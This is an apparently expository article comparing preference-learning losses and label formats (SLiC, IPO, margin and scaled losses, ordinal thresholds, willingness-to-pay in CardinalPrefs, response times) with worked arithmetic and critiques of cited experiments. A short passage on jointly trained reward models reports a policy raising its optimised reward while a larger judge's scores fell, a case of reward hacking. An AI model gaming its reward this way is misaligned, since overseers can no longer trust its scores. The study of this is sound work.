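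SLiC brought the hinge to language models. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to human preferences with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}|x)$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model on a target text to keep it near its starting point. With the margin $\delta$ at 1, as in the paper's experiments, a pair stops contributing to the ranking loss once the chosen response is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. In the later variant that uses implicit rewards, a margin of 1 with $\beta$ at 0.1 requires the ratio of the two probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. The value 1 is a convention in both cases, and its practical effect depends on the units of the reward.

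Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC on summaries of Reddit posts. Human raters picked its summary as the best of four 73% of the time, against 13% for the dataset's reference summary. That test compared whole training methods, so it can't isolate the effect of the hinge. When the researchers trained directly on human choices between other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected, but their model's summaries kept getting longer. They suspected this happened because the summaries in the data differed too much from what their model would write. A margin limits how far apart a pair's two probabilities must move, but it doesn't control other changes in the model's output, such as length.

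IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the hinge with a square. Let $h$ be the change, relative to the reference model, in the log-ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. The loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The difference in implicit reward is $d=\beta h$, so every pair has the same target, $d=\tfrac12$. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) places DPO, SLiC and IPO in one family, whose members differ only in the function they apply to this difference. SLiC's hinge loss is zero for any difference above its margin, whereas IPO's squared loss also penalises differences above the target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target strengthens the training signal on pairs whose true difference is small and weakens it on pairs whose true difference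 is large.

When annotators disagree, IPO settles on a compromise. With a choice share of $p$, the average loss is lowest at

$$d=p-\tfrac12$$

A share of 60% gives a difference of 0.10 and a share of 99% gives 0.49, compared with 0.41 and 4.6 under the logistic loss. The difference grows linearly with the share and can't exceed one half. This fits the reward that *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) derives for IPO, which is a response's average chance of winning against responses drawn from the reference model. That chance lies between 0 and 1, so near-unanimity can't produce a very large reward.

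With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 99% preference multiplies the tuned model's odds of giving the favoured response by about 134 under IPO and by 90 billion billion under DPO. Azar and colleagues designed IPO partly to prevent such large shifts. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they feared that DPO would drift towards always giving the same response, and IPO's squared loss discourages large departures from the reference model. But a fixed shift may be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO's target is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant. If the reference model gives the rejected response 1,000 times as often as the chosen one, the rejected response is still about seven times as common after tuning on a unanimous preference with $\beta$ at 0.1.

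### Llama 2's margins

None of these losses uses an annotator's opinion of how much better a response is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked for that opinion. Its annotators chose one of two responses and then labelled the choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The loss for the reward model subtracts a margin $m$ that depends on the label:

$$-\log\sigma(d-m)$$

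One set of margins was 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest label to the weakest. Each label is treated as the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. A "significantly better" pair with a reward difference of 3 has a loss of 0.69, the same as an unlabelled pair with equal rewards. Unlike the hinge loss, this loss still favours a larger difference after the margin is reached. Its gradient has a magnitude of 0.5 at the margin and shrinks as the difference grows.

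Meta found that the margin could improve the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs of clearly different responses. The margin also pushed rewards towards two extremes, and a larger margin did this more strongly.

The weakest label combines two judgments, since "negligibly better" describes the responses and "unsure" describes the annotator. Someone who suspects that a painkiller dose is wrong but can't confirm it would have to use this label, and the pair would get a margin of 0, as if little were at stake. In Meta's data, annotators also agreed with one another more often on clearly different pairs, and the helpfulness reward model ordered 81% of the "significantly better" pairs correctly, against 55% of the weakest group. A strength label therefore partly repeats information already in the choice share.

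Meta later simplified its approach for Llama 3. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the company merged the top two labels and discarded all pairs with weaker labels.

### HelpSteer2's seven options

Nvidia's annotators, hired through the data company Scale AI, chose among seven options, none of which was a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists three strengths in each direction ("slightly better", "better" and "much better") and a seventh option for pairs in which neither response is valid.

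Under the guidelines, annotators should use "slightly better" only when the responses are equally accurate and follow instructions equally well, but differ in small matters of clarity, formatting or taste. "Better" is for cases where one response is clearly superior but the other is still acceptable. "Much better" applies when only one response is correct or only one follows the instructions. A response that only fixes a typo in the other is therefore "slightly better", while one that fixes a wrong dose is "much better", if annotators notice the error. The guidelines tell them to search the internet when in doubt.

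The scale is less suited to comparing harms. Major differences in readability and formatting also count as "much better", so a badly formatted answer can lose by as much as a false one. An answer that gives a lethal dose and a history essay with a wrong date get the same label. Annotators were judging response quality, and Nvidia had excluded unsafe content from the prompts and responses.

Wang and colleagues proposed a loss that multiplies the logistic loss by the strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

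$$-m\log\sigma(d)$$

Nvidia's researchers compare weighting the loss by preference strength to repeated sampling, since a "much better" pair counts as three copies of a "slightly better" one. The label now sets how much a judgment weighs, rather than a minimum difference between the two responses' scores. The weight changes the outcome only where judgments conflict. When everyone agrees on a pair, it makes training faster, but the loss still falls indefinitely as the difference in scores grows, so training pushes the scores apart with or without the weight.

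Soft labels turn the strength into a probability $q$:

$$-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is RankNet's loss with its target probability restored. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. The loss is then lowest when the two responses' scores differ by $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.1, so even a single label has a finite target. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% as possible values for four labels and credit the approach to Gunter and colleagues' 2024 report on Apple's language models.

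Soft labels treat the strength of a preference as a prediction of how many people share it, which raises the typo problem again. Nearly everyone prefers the correctly spelled answer, so an annotator who follows Liu and colleagues' wording should give that preference the strongest label.

Their method also requires labels that are right on average, so that the mean label for a pair equals the true share of the population that prefers a given response. They prove that, under this assumption, finer labels reduce a model's tendency to fit noise. In their experiments, a small Llama model ordered 76.7% of pairs correctly on an outside benchmark when trained on two-way labels, and 81.0% when trained on five-level labels. A larger reward model generated all the labels in a way designed to satisfy the assumption. Human annotators may well be worse at guessing what share of the population agrees with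 them.

Regression dispenses with comparisons. HelpSteer2's annotators also rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, and a regression reward model learns to predict the rating $s$ by minimising

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

Training a model to predict ratings treats each rating as a quantity. It assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and that a 3 on one prompt equals a 3 on another. In return, the reward has a fixed meaning, with 4 standing for a perfectly helpful response on any prompt. Nvidia's best pairwise model, in contrast, gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7 on a public benchmark, where a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one.

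However, ratings miss small differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators comparing them side by side still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

### One disagreement under five losses

Suppose 60% of annotators find response A slightly better than response B (strength 1), while 40% find B much better (strength 3). The table gives the reward difference that minimizes each loss. The soft labels are 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for "much better". For regression, the first group rates A one point above B, and the second rates B three points above A.

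| Loss | Formula for one judgment | What "much better" means | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | The same as "slightly better" | 0.41 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(d-m)$ | The lead should be 3 | 0.40 |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(d)$ | The choice counts three times | −0.69 |
| Soft label | $-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$ | 95% of people would agree | −0.12 |
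| Regression | $(r-s)^2$ | The ratings differ by 3 points | −0.60 |

The scaled loss gives A a total weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B a total weight of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the logarithm of 0.6/1.2 is −0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that initially gave both responses equally often would end up giving B 1,024 times as often as A. Under the plain loss, it would give A 58 times as often as B.

The margin loss uses the same labels and yet almost reproduces the plain result. To find its minimum, set the opposing forces equal:

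$$0.6\,\sigma(1-d)=0.4\,\sigma(d+3)$$

The solution is $d\approx0.40$. No judgment can push with a force greater than 1, and each judgment for B already pushes with a force of 0.97. A larger margin for B therefore changes little, and even an infinite one would leave A ahead by 0.31. Margins can widen a lead that annotators agree on, but they give a strongly opposed minority little extra influence.

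Whether that minority should prevail depends on why its members chose the strong label. If A is polished but contains a wrong dose that only 40% of annotators noticed, the scaled loss favors the right answer. But if those annotators call every response they prefer "much better", the loss triples the weight of their votes only because of how they use the label.

Nvidia resolved such disagreements when it prepared the data, before any loss was applied. Three to five people judged most pairs. Nvidia kept the three most similar labels for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five annotators split as in the example, with three finding A slightly better and two finding B much better. The three most similar labels are the three for A, so Nvidia discards the two strong preferences for B and the pair enters training as "A is slightly better". If there are only three annotators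 and they split two to one, their labels span four points and the pair is removed. Nvidia removed every pair whose three labels spanned more than two points, about 10% of the total.

The scaled loss therefore never weighs two annotators' judgments of the same pair against each other, but it does weigh judgments of different pairs that the reward model treats as similar. If polished answers are slightly better in 60% of such pairs and plain ones are much better in the other 40%, the arithmetic in the table applies again.

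Filtering, along with the removal of near-ties, raised agreement among annotators from 0.49 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Filtering also seems to have improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues' best reward model before a final adjustment scored 93.7 on the benchmark they used, compared with 92.7 when they kept the pairs with wide disagreement and 92.3 when they used all the labels instead of the closest three. But that benchmark has one correct answer for each pair, so it can't measure what a model loses when the filter removes a disagreement about values.

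### Nvidia's comparison of 2024

Before HelpSteer2, it was hard to tell whether pairwise or regression reward models worked better, because the public datasets for each contained different prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, with ratings collected for the regression loss and comparisons for the pairwise loss. They trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. After filtering, they had 6,766 pairs for training the pairwise models.

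The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score a known better response above a worse one. Its overall score averages the accuracy in four categories. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, and regression on all five attributes scored 92.4. The pairwise losses gave these results:

| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained from the helpfulness regression model |
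|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Nvidia raised the last model's score to 94.1 by moving its weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them. On 1 October 2024, this was the highest score among more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard.

The researchers concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little if the loss makes full use of the information in the labels. But the margin loss also uses the strength labels, and it did little better than the plain loss. The two tied when both started from the language model, and the margin loss led by only 0.3 points when both started from the regression model. The researchers' worked examples suggest a reason. When the label is "much better" and the model has the order right with a reward difference of 1, the margin loss is 2.13, the same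 as when the model gets a "slightly better" pair wrong by 1. The scaled loss is 0.94 in the first case and 1.31 in the second. Its heaviest penalties are for pairs in the wrong order, which are the only errors that RewardBench counts.

Models with equal totals also had different strengths. The margin model beat the plain one on safety, 94.6 to 90.5, but lost on reasoning, 94.8 to 97.9. The scaled loss gained most on the hardest chat comparisons, where it scored 83.5 against 80.3 for the plain loss, but it also lost some accuracy on reasoning.

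The scaled loss's 1.2-point lead is suggestive but not conclusive. For each model, the researchers evaluated several checkpoints and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, which somewhat inflates all the scores. RewardBench's maintainer later told them that 42 training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, and the score of 93.7 fell to 93.3 when they removed those prompts.

### Learned thresholds

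The numbers 1, 2 and 3 in these losses are guesses. Nothing in the data shows that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better", or that it should require a lead of 3. Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin, scaled and soft-label losses aren't based on any account of how people assign labels. The researchers take one from ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings.

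In their model, an annotator perceives the reward difference with some random error and reports the band into which it falls. Six thresholds divide the line of possible differences into seven bands, three for each direction and one in the middle for "about equal". If a label's band runs from $a$ to $b$, its probability at a reward difference $d$ is

$$\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(a-d)$$

If the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, then at a reward difference of 2 the model gives a probability of 27% to "much better", 35% to "better", 20% to "slightly better", 11% to "about equal", and 8% to a preference for the other response. With a single threshold at zero, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

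Training minimises the negative logarithm of the observed label's probability and adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. The slope of the loss for one label is

$$1-\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(a-d)$$

which is zero when $d$ lies halfway between $a$ and $b$. With the thresholds above, a "slightly better" label is best satisfied at a difference of exactly 1. If the difference is 4, the label pulls it back down. Under the plain, margin and scaled losses, by contrast, every label pushes the rewards further apart, so "slightly better" can never be evidence that a difference is too large. Only the outermost band has no upper limit, which means that "much better" still pushes without end. In the example of the divided annotators, these thresholds would put B ahead by about 0.51.

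Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds to keep the rewards and thresholds from growing without limit. Without the penalty, if the rewards and thresholds fit all the labels, doubling them all would lower the loss further.

They trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and on its successor HelpSteer3. The Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors on RewardBench with the plain logistic loss and 282 with the ordinal loss. The average margin by which the wrong response outscored the right one fell from 3.83 to 0.50, and the largest fell from about 20 to about 2.5.

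The size of the errors depends on the units of the reward, though their number doesn't. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards in a narrow range, while the plain model has no such restraint. Afsharrad and colleagues compare the raw differences without putting them on a common scale. Some of the 87% drop in average error size must therefore come from smaller units, but their figures don't show how much.

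Against other losses that use strength labels, the advantage is less regular. These are average RewardBench scores, in percent, for the version with symmetric thresholds:

| Training data and starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
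| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

A simpler loss does best in three of the six settings. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the margin loss beat the symmetric ordinal loss in two of the six settings. The scaled loss did better than the margin loss in five rows of the table, in line with Nvidia's result, but scored 4.5 points lower with Llama and HelpSteer2, the combination closest to Nvidia's own. Each figure comes from a single random seed, and the ranking of the losses changes so much from row to row that small differences probably mean little.

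The ordinal loss has a clearer advantage in predicting the labels. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to reward models they had already trained with the other losses, and the best of those scored 16% and 49%. Reward differences from the simpler losses evidently don't closely match the strengths that annotators reported, even when the order is right.

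In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label one step up or down the scale, and the RewardBench score barely changed (84.6, against 84.3 with the original labels). They take this as evidence of robustness to annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. But they chose the direction of each move at random, so the errors mostly cancelled out. The experiment didn't test annotators who always exaggerate and so shift the labels in one direction.

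### Strength labels and the tuned model

A better reward model is only useful if it leads to a better language model, and the evidence for that is weaker. Wang and colleagues built margin and scaled versions of DPO and trained a model with each on the same pairs. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests with an AI judge, plain DPO scored 52.8, margin DPO 52.6 and scaled DPO 52.9, with uncertainties of almost 3 points. Results on two other tests were also nearly equal. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model reached 85.0 on Arena Hard, but they didn't repeat that training with a reward model that ignored strength, so the gain may come more from the training method than from the labels.

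Ratings may also make a reward model harder to exploit. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network on both ordinary choices and HelpSteer2's ratings, with a separate output for each. They then optimised a small language model against it, using prompts unlike those in the training data, and scored the results with a larger reward model. In one experiment, with two rival methods, the larger model's scores fell while the reward being optimised rose. The jointly trained model beat all its rivals, even when the researchers used only its output for choices. Learning to predict the ratings had apparently changed which features of a response the network picked up.

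The scale limits how much strength labels can do. In the earlier medical example, annotators find confident prose slightly better on nine questions out of ten, but on the tenth it hides a wrong dose. If the reward model picks up only the style, the plain loss weighs the judgments 9 to 1 in favour of confidence, and the scaled loss weighs them 9 to 3. The reward difference falls from 2.2 to 1.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the tuned model then favours confident prose by a factor of 59,000 instead of 3.5 billion, so either way it almost never gives cautious answers. With weights of 1 and 3, cautious answers get the higher reward only if the dangerous error occurs in more than a quarter of the pairs. Annotators who consider the wrong dose a hundred times worse than dull prose have no label for that judgment.

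## Willingness to pay in the CardinalPrefs experiment

An annotator who thinks a wrong dose is a hundred times worse than dull prose could offer 100 dollars to correct the dose and 1 dollar to improve the prose. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 such valuations in a dataset called CardinalPrefs and trained language models on them. They also proved that a developer can't always tell which of two models is better from choices between responses, however many choices the developer collects.

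### Two models and two prompts

Suppose a developer has to release one of two models, which differ on only two prompts. When a user asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, the careful model gives the right figure and the polished model gives a dangerous one. When a user asks for a wedding toast, the careful model writes a flat one and the polished model writes a charming one. The preference data records only that the right dose beats the dangerous one and that the charming toast beats the flat one.

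Two developers could agree with both of these choices but want different models. One cares most about the dose and wants the careful model, while the other sells a speechwriting service, cares most about the toast and wants the polished model. Their data is identical, so a training algorithm whose only inputs are the data and the two candidates must return the same model to both, and one developer gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons on these prompts would only repeat the same two choices.

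That is essentially the whole proof. In the general statement, $D$ is a set of choices between responses, $\mathcal F$ is the set of feasible models, and $f$ is an algorithm that picks a model from $\mathcal F$. Whatever the size of $D$, there is no $f$ for which

$$f(D,\mathcal F)\succsim \pi \quad\text{for all } \pi\in\mathcal F$$

holds for every feasible set and every possible preference $\succsim$ over models. The result covers DPO, reinforcement learning with a reward model, and any other method whose only human input is choices between responses to the same prompt. Verbal strength labels fall outside it, but they leave the same ambiguity when both improvements get the top label.

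The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so an algorithm may still pick a good model most of the time. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same distinction for groups of annotators, saying that comparisons can't exactly identify the response with the highest average reward, but a model trained on them may still come close.

### The theorem's assumptions

The theorem concerns a single evaluator, whom Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer, so it doesn't address disagreement between people. The evaluator's preferences over models must satisfy four axioms from expected-utility theory. The evaluator can rank any two models (completeness) and never ranks them in a circle (transitivity). For any model ranked between two others, the evaluator considers some random mixture of the other two equally good (continuity). Mixing each of two models with the same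 third model, in the same proportion, never reverses the evaluator's preference between them (independence).

Under these axioms, the evaluator ranks models by a sum of expected rewards:

$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)$$

The reward $r$ includes how important each prompt is. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding a constant to the rewards for any one prompt, leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Multiplying the rewards for the painkiller prompt alone by 1,000 can reverse the ranking without changing any of the choices in the data.

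The sum also excludes interactions between prompts. A developer violates the independence axiom if they think that one lethal answer ruins a model and that a second does little further damage.

The theorem also requires a limited set of feasible models. If training could produce any combination of answers, the developer would take both the right dose and the charming toast, and choices would be enough to identify them. Real networks have finite capacity, and the KL penalty keeps them near the reference model, so improving the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) similarly finds that the order of the responses is generally enough to determine the tuned model only when there is no KL penalty.

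To check whether such tradeoffs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start. Some of this may be an ordinary failure to generalize, since the model wasn't trained on those examples.

The proof also assumes that choices contain no noise. If annotators sometimes choose differently on the same pair, the share of choices for each option might reveal the missing preference strengths, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Whitfill and Slocum reject this because a typo and a dangerous dose can produce the same share, and because most pairs have only one label.

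### Money as a label

Economists use willingness to pay, the most someone would give up to get something, to measure how strongly people want it. In Whitfill and Slocum's labelling software, annotators put the better response on top and enter the largest amount they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. If $w$ is the amount for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the loss for that pair is

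$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

A reward model can learn from this loss directly. With the implicit reward in place of $r$, it becomes a loss for the language model itself, which Whitfill and Slocum call CDPO, for cardinal DPO:

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-w\right)^2$$

IPO has the same squared form, but its target is one half for every pair, whereas CDPO's target is the amount the annotator entered.

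Before training starts, all implicit rewards are zero and the slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is $-2w$. The initial slope is therefore 500 times as steep for a correction worth 100 dollars as for one worth 20 cents, whereas under DPO it would be the same for both.

If several people judge the same pair, the loss is lowest at the average of the amounts they would pay. Suppose 70% of annotators would pay 100 dollars to correct the painkiller dose, while the other 30% miss the error and would pay 20 cents for the dangerous answer because it reads better. The average is about 70 dollars in favour of the right dose, far more than the 20 cents that fixing a typo might be worth, whereas the logistic loss put the typo fix ahead.

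Averaging also makes the loss sensitive to mistakes. If 100 similar pairs are worth 10 dollars each and one annotator types 1,000 by accident, the average roughly doubles.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that training a reward model on these amounts and then maximizing its reward over the feasible models always finds the best one. The proof assumes that the amounts are accurate and that the data covers every prompt and every pair of responses, which no real dataset does. Willingness to pay has the same limit that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns of for Bradley-Terry and DPO, which identify reward differences only within the range of comparisons that the data covers.

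### The CardinalPrefs dataset

The prompts and responses came from Anthropic's HH dataset and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, at about $15 an hour. The annotators reported that entering an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the response they preferred. Only one annotator gave an amount for each pair in the training data. On a small separate set that several annotators judged, they agreed about 67% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's annotators.

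As a check on quality, Whitfill and Slocum show one randomly chosen pair with a high amount and one with a low amount. In the low pair (0.13), both responses explain the term "nuclear family", but one is more formal. In the high pair (6.34), one response lists common data structures and the other consists only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, so it was probably damaged during data handling. The annotator was right to value a real answer more, but the example is weak evidence of how people weigh a factual error against good style.

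Two statistical checks are also weaker than they look. Whitfill and Slocum found that the amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, and they take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But the model's assumption is about how judgments of the same pair vary, and their distribution pools thousands of different pairs. They also found that CDPO's reward differences predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's. CDPO is trained on that error and DPO isn't, so CDPO would have an advantage even if the amounts added little information beyond the choices.

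### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the theorem's central claim on a small scale. Whitfill and Slocum took two models that differed on three prompts and let training change only the proportion in which they were mixed. Annotators chose between the responses to each prompt, stated their willingness to pay, and then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured that model in 90.3% of 401 trials, and DPO in 83.3%.

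If each model gives one fixed response per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, while CDPO favours the model with the larger total willingness to pay. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials, in which CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because both methods counted as right when the annotator was indifferent between the models, which seems to have happened in 12 of the 48 trials.

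This is the best evidence in the paper because it measures preferences over models directly. But people who have just put a price on three improvements may add up the prices when asked for an overall verdict, which would favour CDPO. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the true gap may be smaller than seven points.

In the second experiment, a reward model served as the annotator. It scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, and Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the results. CDPO received the exact reward differences, while DPO received only their signs. CDPO improved average reward over the starting model by 50% more than DPO did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The two methods ordered pairs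 with small reward differences about equally well, and CDPO's advantage grew with the size of the difference. But the labels had no noise, and the reward model that produced them also scored the trained models' responses. The result therefore shows how much exact preference strengths could help, though people can't be expected to provide strengths that exact.

The third experiment used the same training procedure with human willingness-to-pay amounts. Whitfill and Slocum measured how often each model favoured the preferred response in held-out pairs. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the importance of each difference between the responses and classify it as substance or style.

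| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Plain accuracy barely changed, but CDPO did better on pairs for which annotators would pay more and worse on matters of style. The theory predicts this tradeoff when a model can't improve everywhere. On tests with objective answers, such as the general-knowledge exam MMLU, the two models scored within half a point of each other.

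However, the accuracy figures are very low. Guessing would give 50%, and even the CDPO model favoured the worse response more often than the better one when the two differed in substance. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for this experiment and don't say how many pairs were in each category. The two style figures equal 6/9 and 5/9, so there may have been very few style pairs.

The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, DPO's plain accuracy was 50% and CDPO's was 65%. At 0.25, both fell to 34%. CDPO did better on the weighted measures at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain.

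### Stated amounts and real values

Annotators stated what they would pay for a better response, but none of them paid. Whitfill and Slocum defend using stated amounts by citing research in experimental economics that, as they describe it, found no major difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. If everyone overstated by the same factor, the ranking of models would stay the same. The ranking could change if people overstated more for some kinds of improvement than for others, for example because a large offer for medical accuracy sounds responsible.

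Annotators with a stake in the result would also have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in ordinary preference tuning on pooled, noisy choices, people gain by reporting stronger preferences than they hold, and gain more the further they exaggerate. Exaggerating is even easier when annotators can just type a larger dollar amount. Real payments would make it expensive, but they are hard to arrange for a response on a screen.

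The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth 90 dollars is 90 times as valuable as one worth 1 dollar. This is doubtful for large amounts. If someone has 100 dollars to spend and values money logarithmically, giving up 90 dollars reduces their utility about 229 times as much as giving up 1. Their stated amounts would understate the relative importance of the larger improvement by more than half. An annotator earning 15 dollars an hour also can't offer a sum that reflects the harm of a lethal dose to thousands of users.

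To put annotators on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This is harmless for a single evaluator, but with several it amounts to a decision about how to compare the strength of preferences between people. It can also erase real differences between prompts, because the annotators judged different pairs in the training data. If one annotator judged mostly medical questions and another mostly poems, the division would shrink the medical amounts to the same spread as the poetry amounts. Some annotators gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of dollar amounts, and the dataset mixes the two.

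The experiments used five annotators and one small model, so they can't show how well the method would work with a large and varied workforce, or with a model that already answers most questions correctly.

### Comparing and scoring

Developers have long preferred comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent numbers. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In each of seven experiments, 100 workers answered the same set of questions, either giving a number for each item or picking the item with the larger number from each pair. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors in both groups. For two tasks without correct answers, they counted disagreements between workers instead.

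| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
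| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People were faster and more accurate in every task when they compared two items than when they scored each one. Scores can be sorted, so in principle they contain all the information that comparisons do. But people evidently don't compare two items by scoring each one and checking which score is higher, so asking for a comparison directly gives a less noisy answer.

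A comparison carries less information than a number, so the better method depends on how noisy each one is. Shah and colleagues found that the expected error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as the number of judgments grows, so if comparisons are more accurate with a hundred judgments, they should also be more accurate with a million. They recommend trying both methods on a few questions with known answers and choosing comparisons if their noise is low enough.

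When five workers' answers were pooled to estimate the actual quantities, comparisons had about half the squared error of scoring for distances between cities (0.17 against 0.33). For spelling mistakes, where the two methods had similar noise, their errors were almost the same (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scoring).

These results count only partly against willingness to pay. Workers in Shah and colleagues' 2014 study scored items one at a time, whereas CardinalPrefs annotators look at two responses side by side and put a number on the difference. That may explain why scoring took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as comparing in the 2014 study, while stating an amount added no more than about 10% to the CardinalPrefs annotators' time.

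Noise in the amounts is a different problem from the one in the theorem. Shah and colleagues recover quantities from comparisons by assuming that errors have the same spread for every pair, so the frequency of errors indicates the distance between items. In the example of the dose and the toast, every choice is accurate, so there are no errors from which to infer distance, and the choices don't determine the answer. More data can average out random errors in the amounts, but more choices between responses can't supply the missing information. A developer who mainly wants to improve answers within each prompt may reasonably prefer the less noisy comparisons, while one who faces serious tradeoffs between prompts has more reason to accept noisy amounts.

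### Response time as a sign of strength

A third option is to infer strength from how people choose, without asking for a number. Psychologists have found that people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, describe the standard explanation, the drift-diffusion model. In this account, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. The average speed of the drift towards a threshold is the reward difference $d$. With thresholds at 1 and −1, the choice share and the average response time are

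$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}},\qquad \mathbb E[T]=\frac{\tanh d}{d}$$

The choice share follows the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a change of units. When $d$ rises from 2 to 4, the share only rises from 98.2% to 99.97%, a difference that would take hundreds of repeated choices to detect. The average response time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. Response times are therefore most useful for strong preferences, where choices are least informative about strength.

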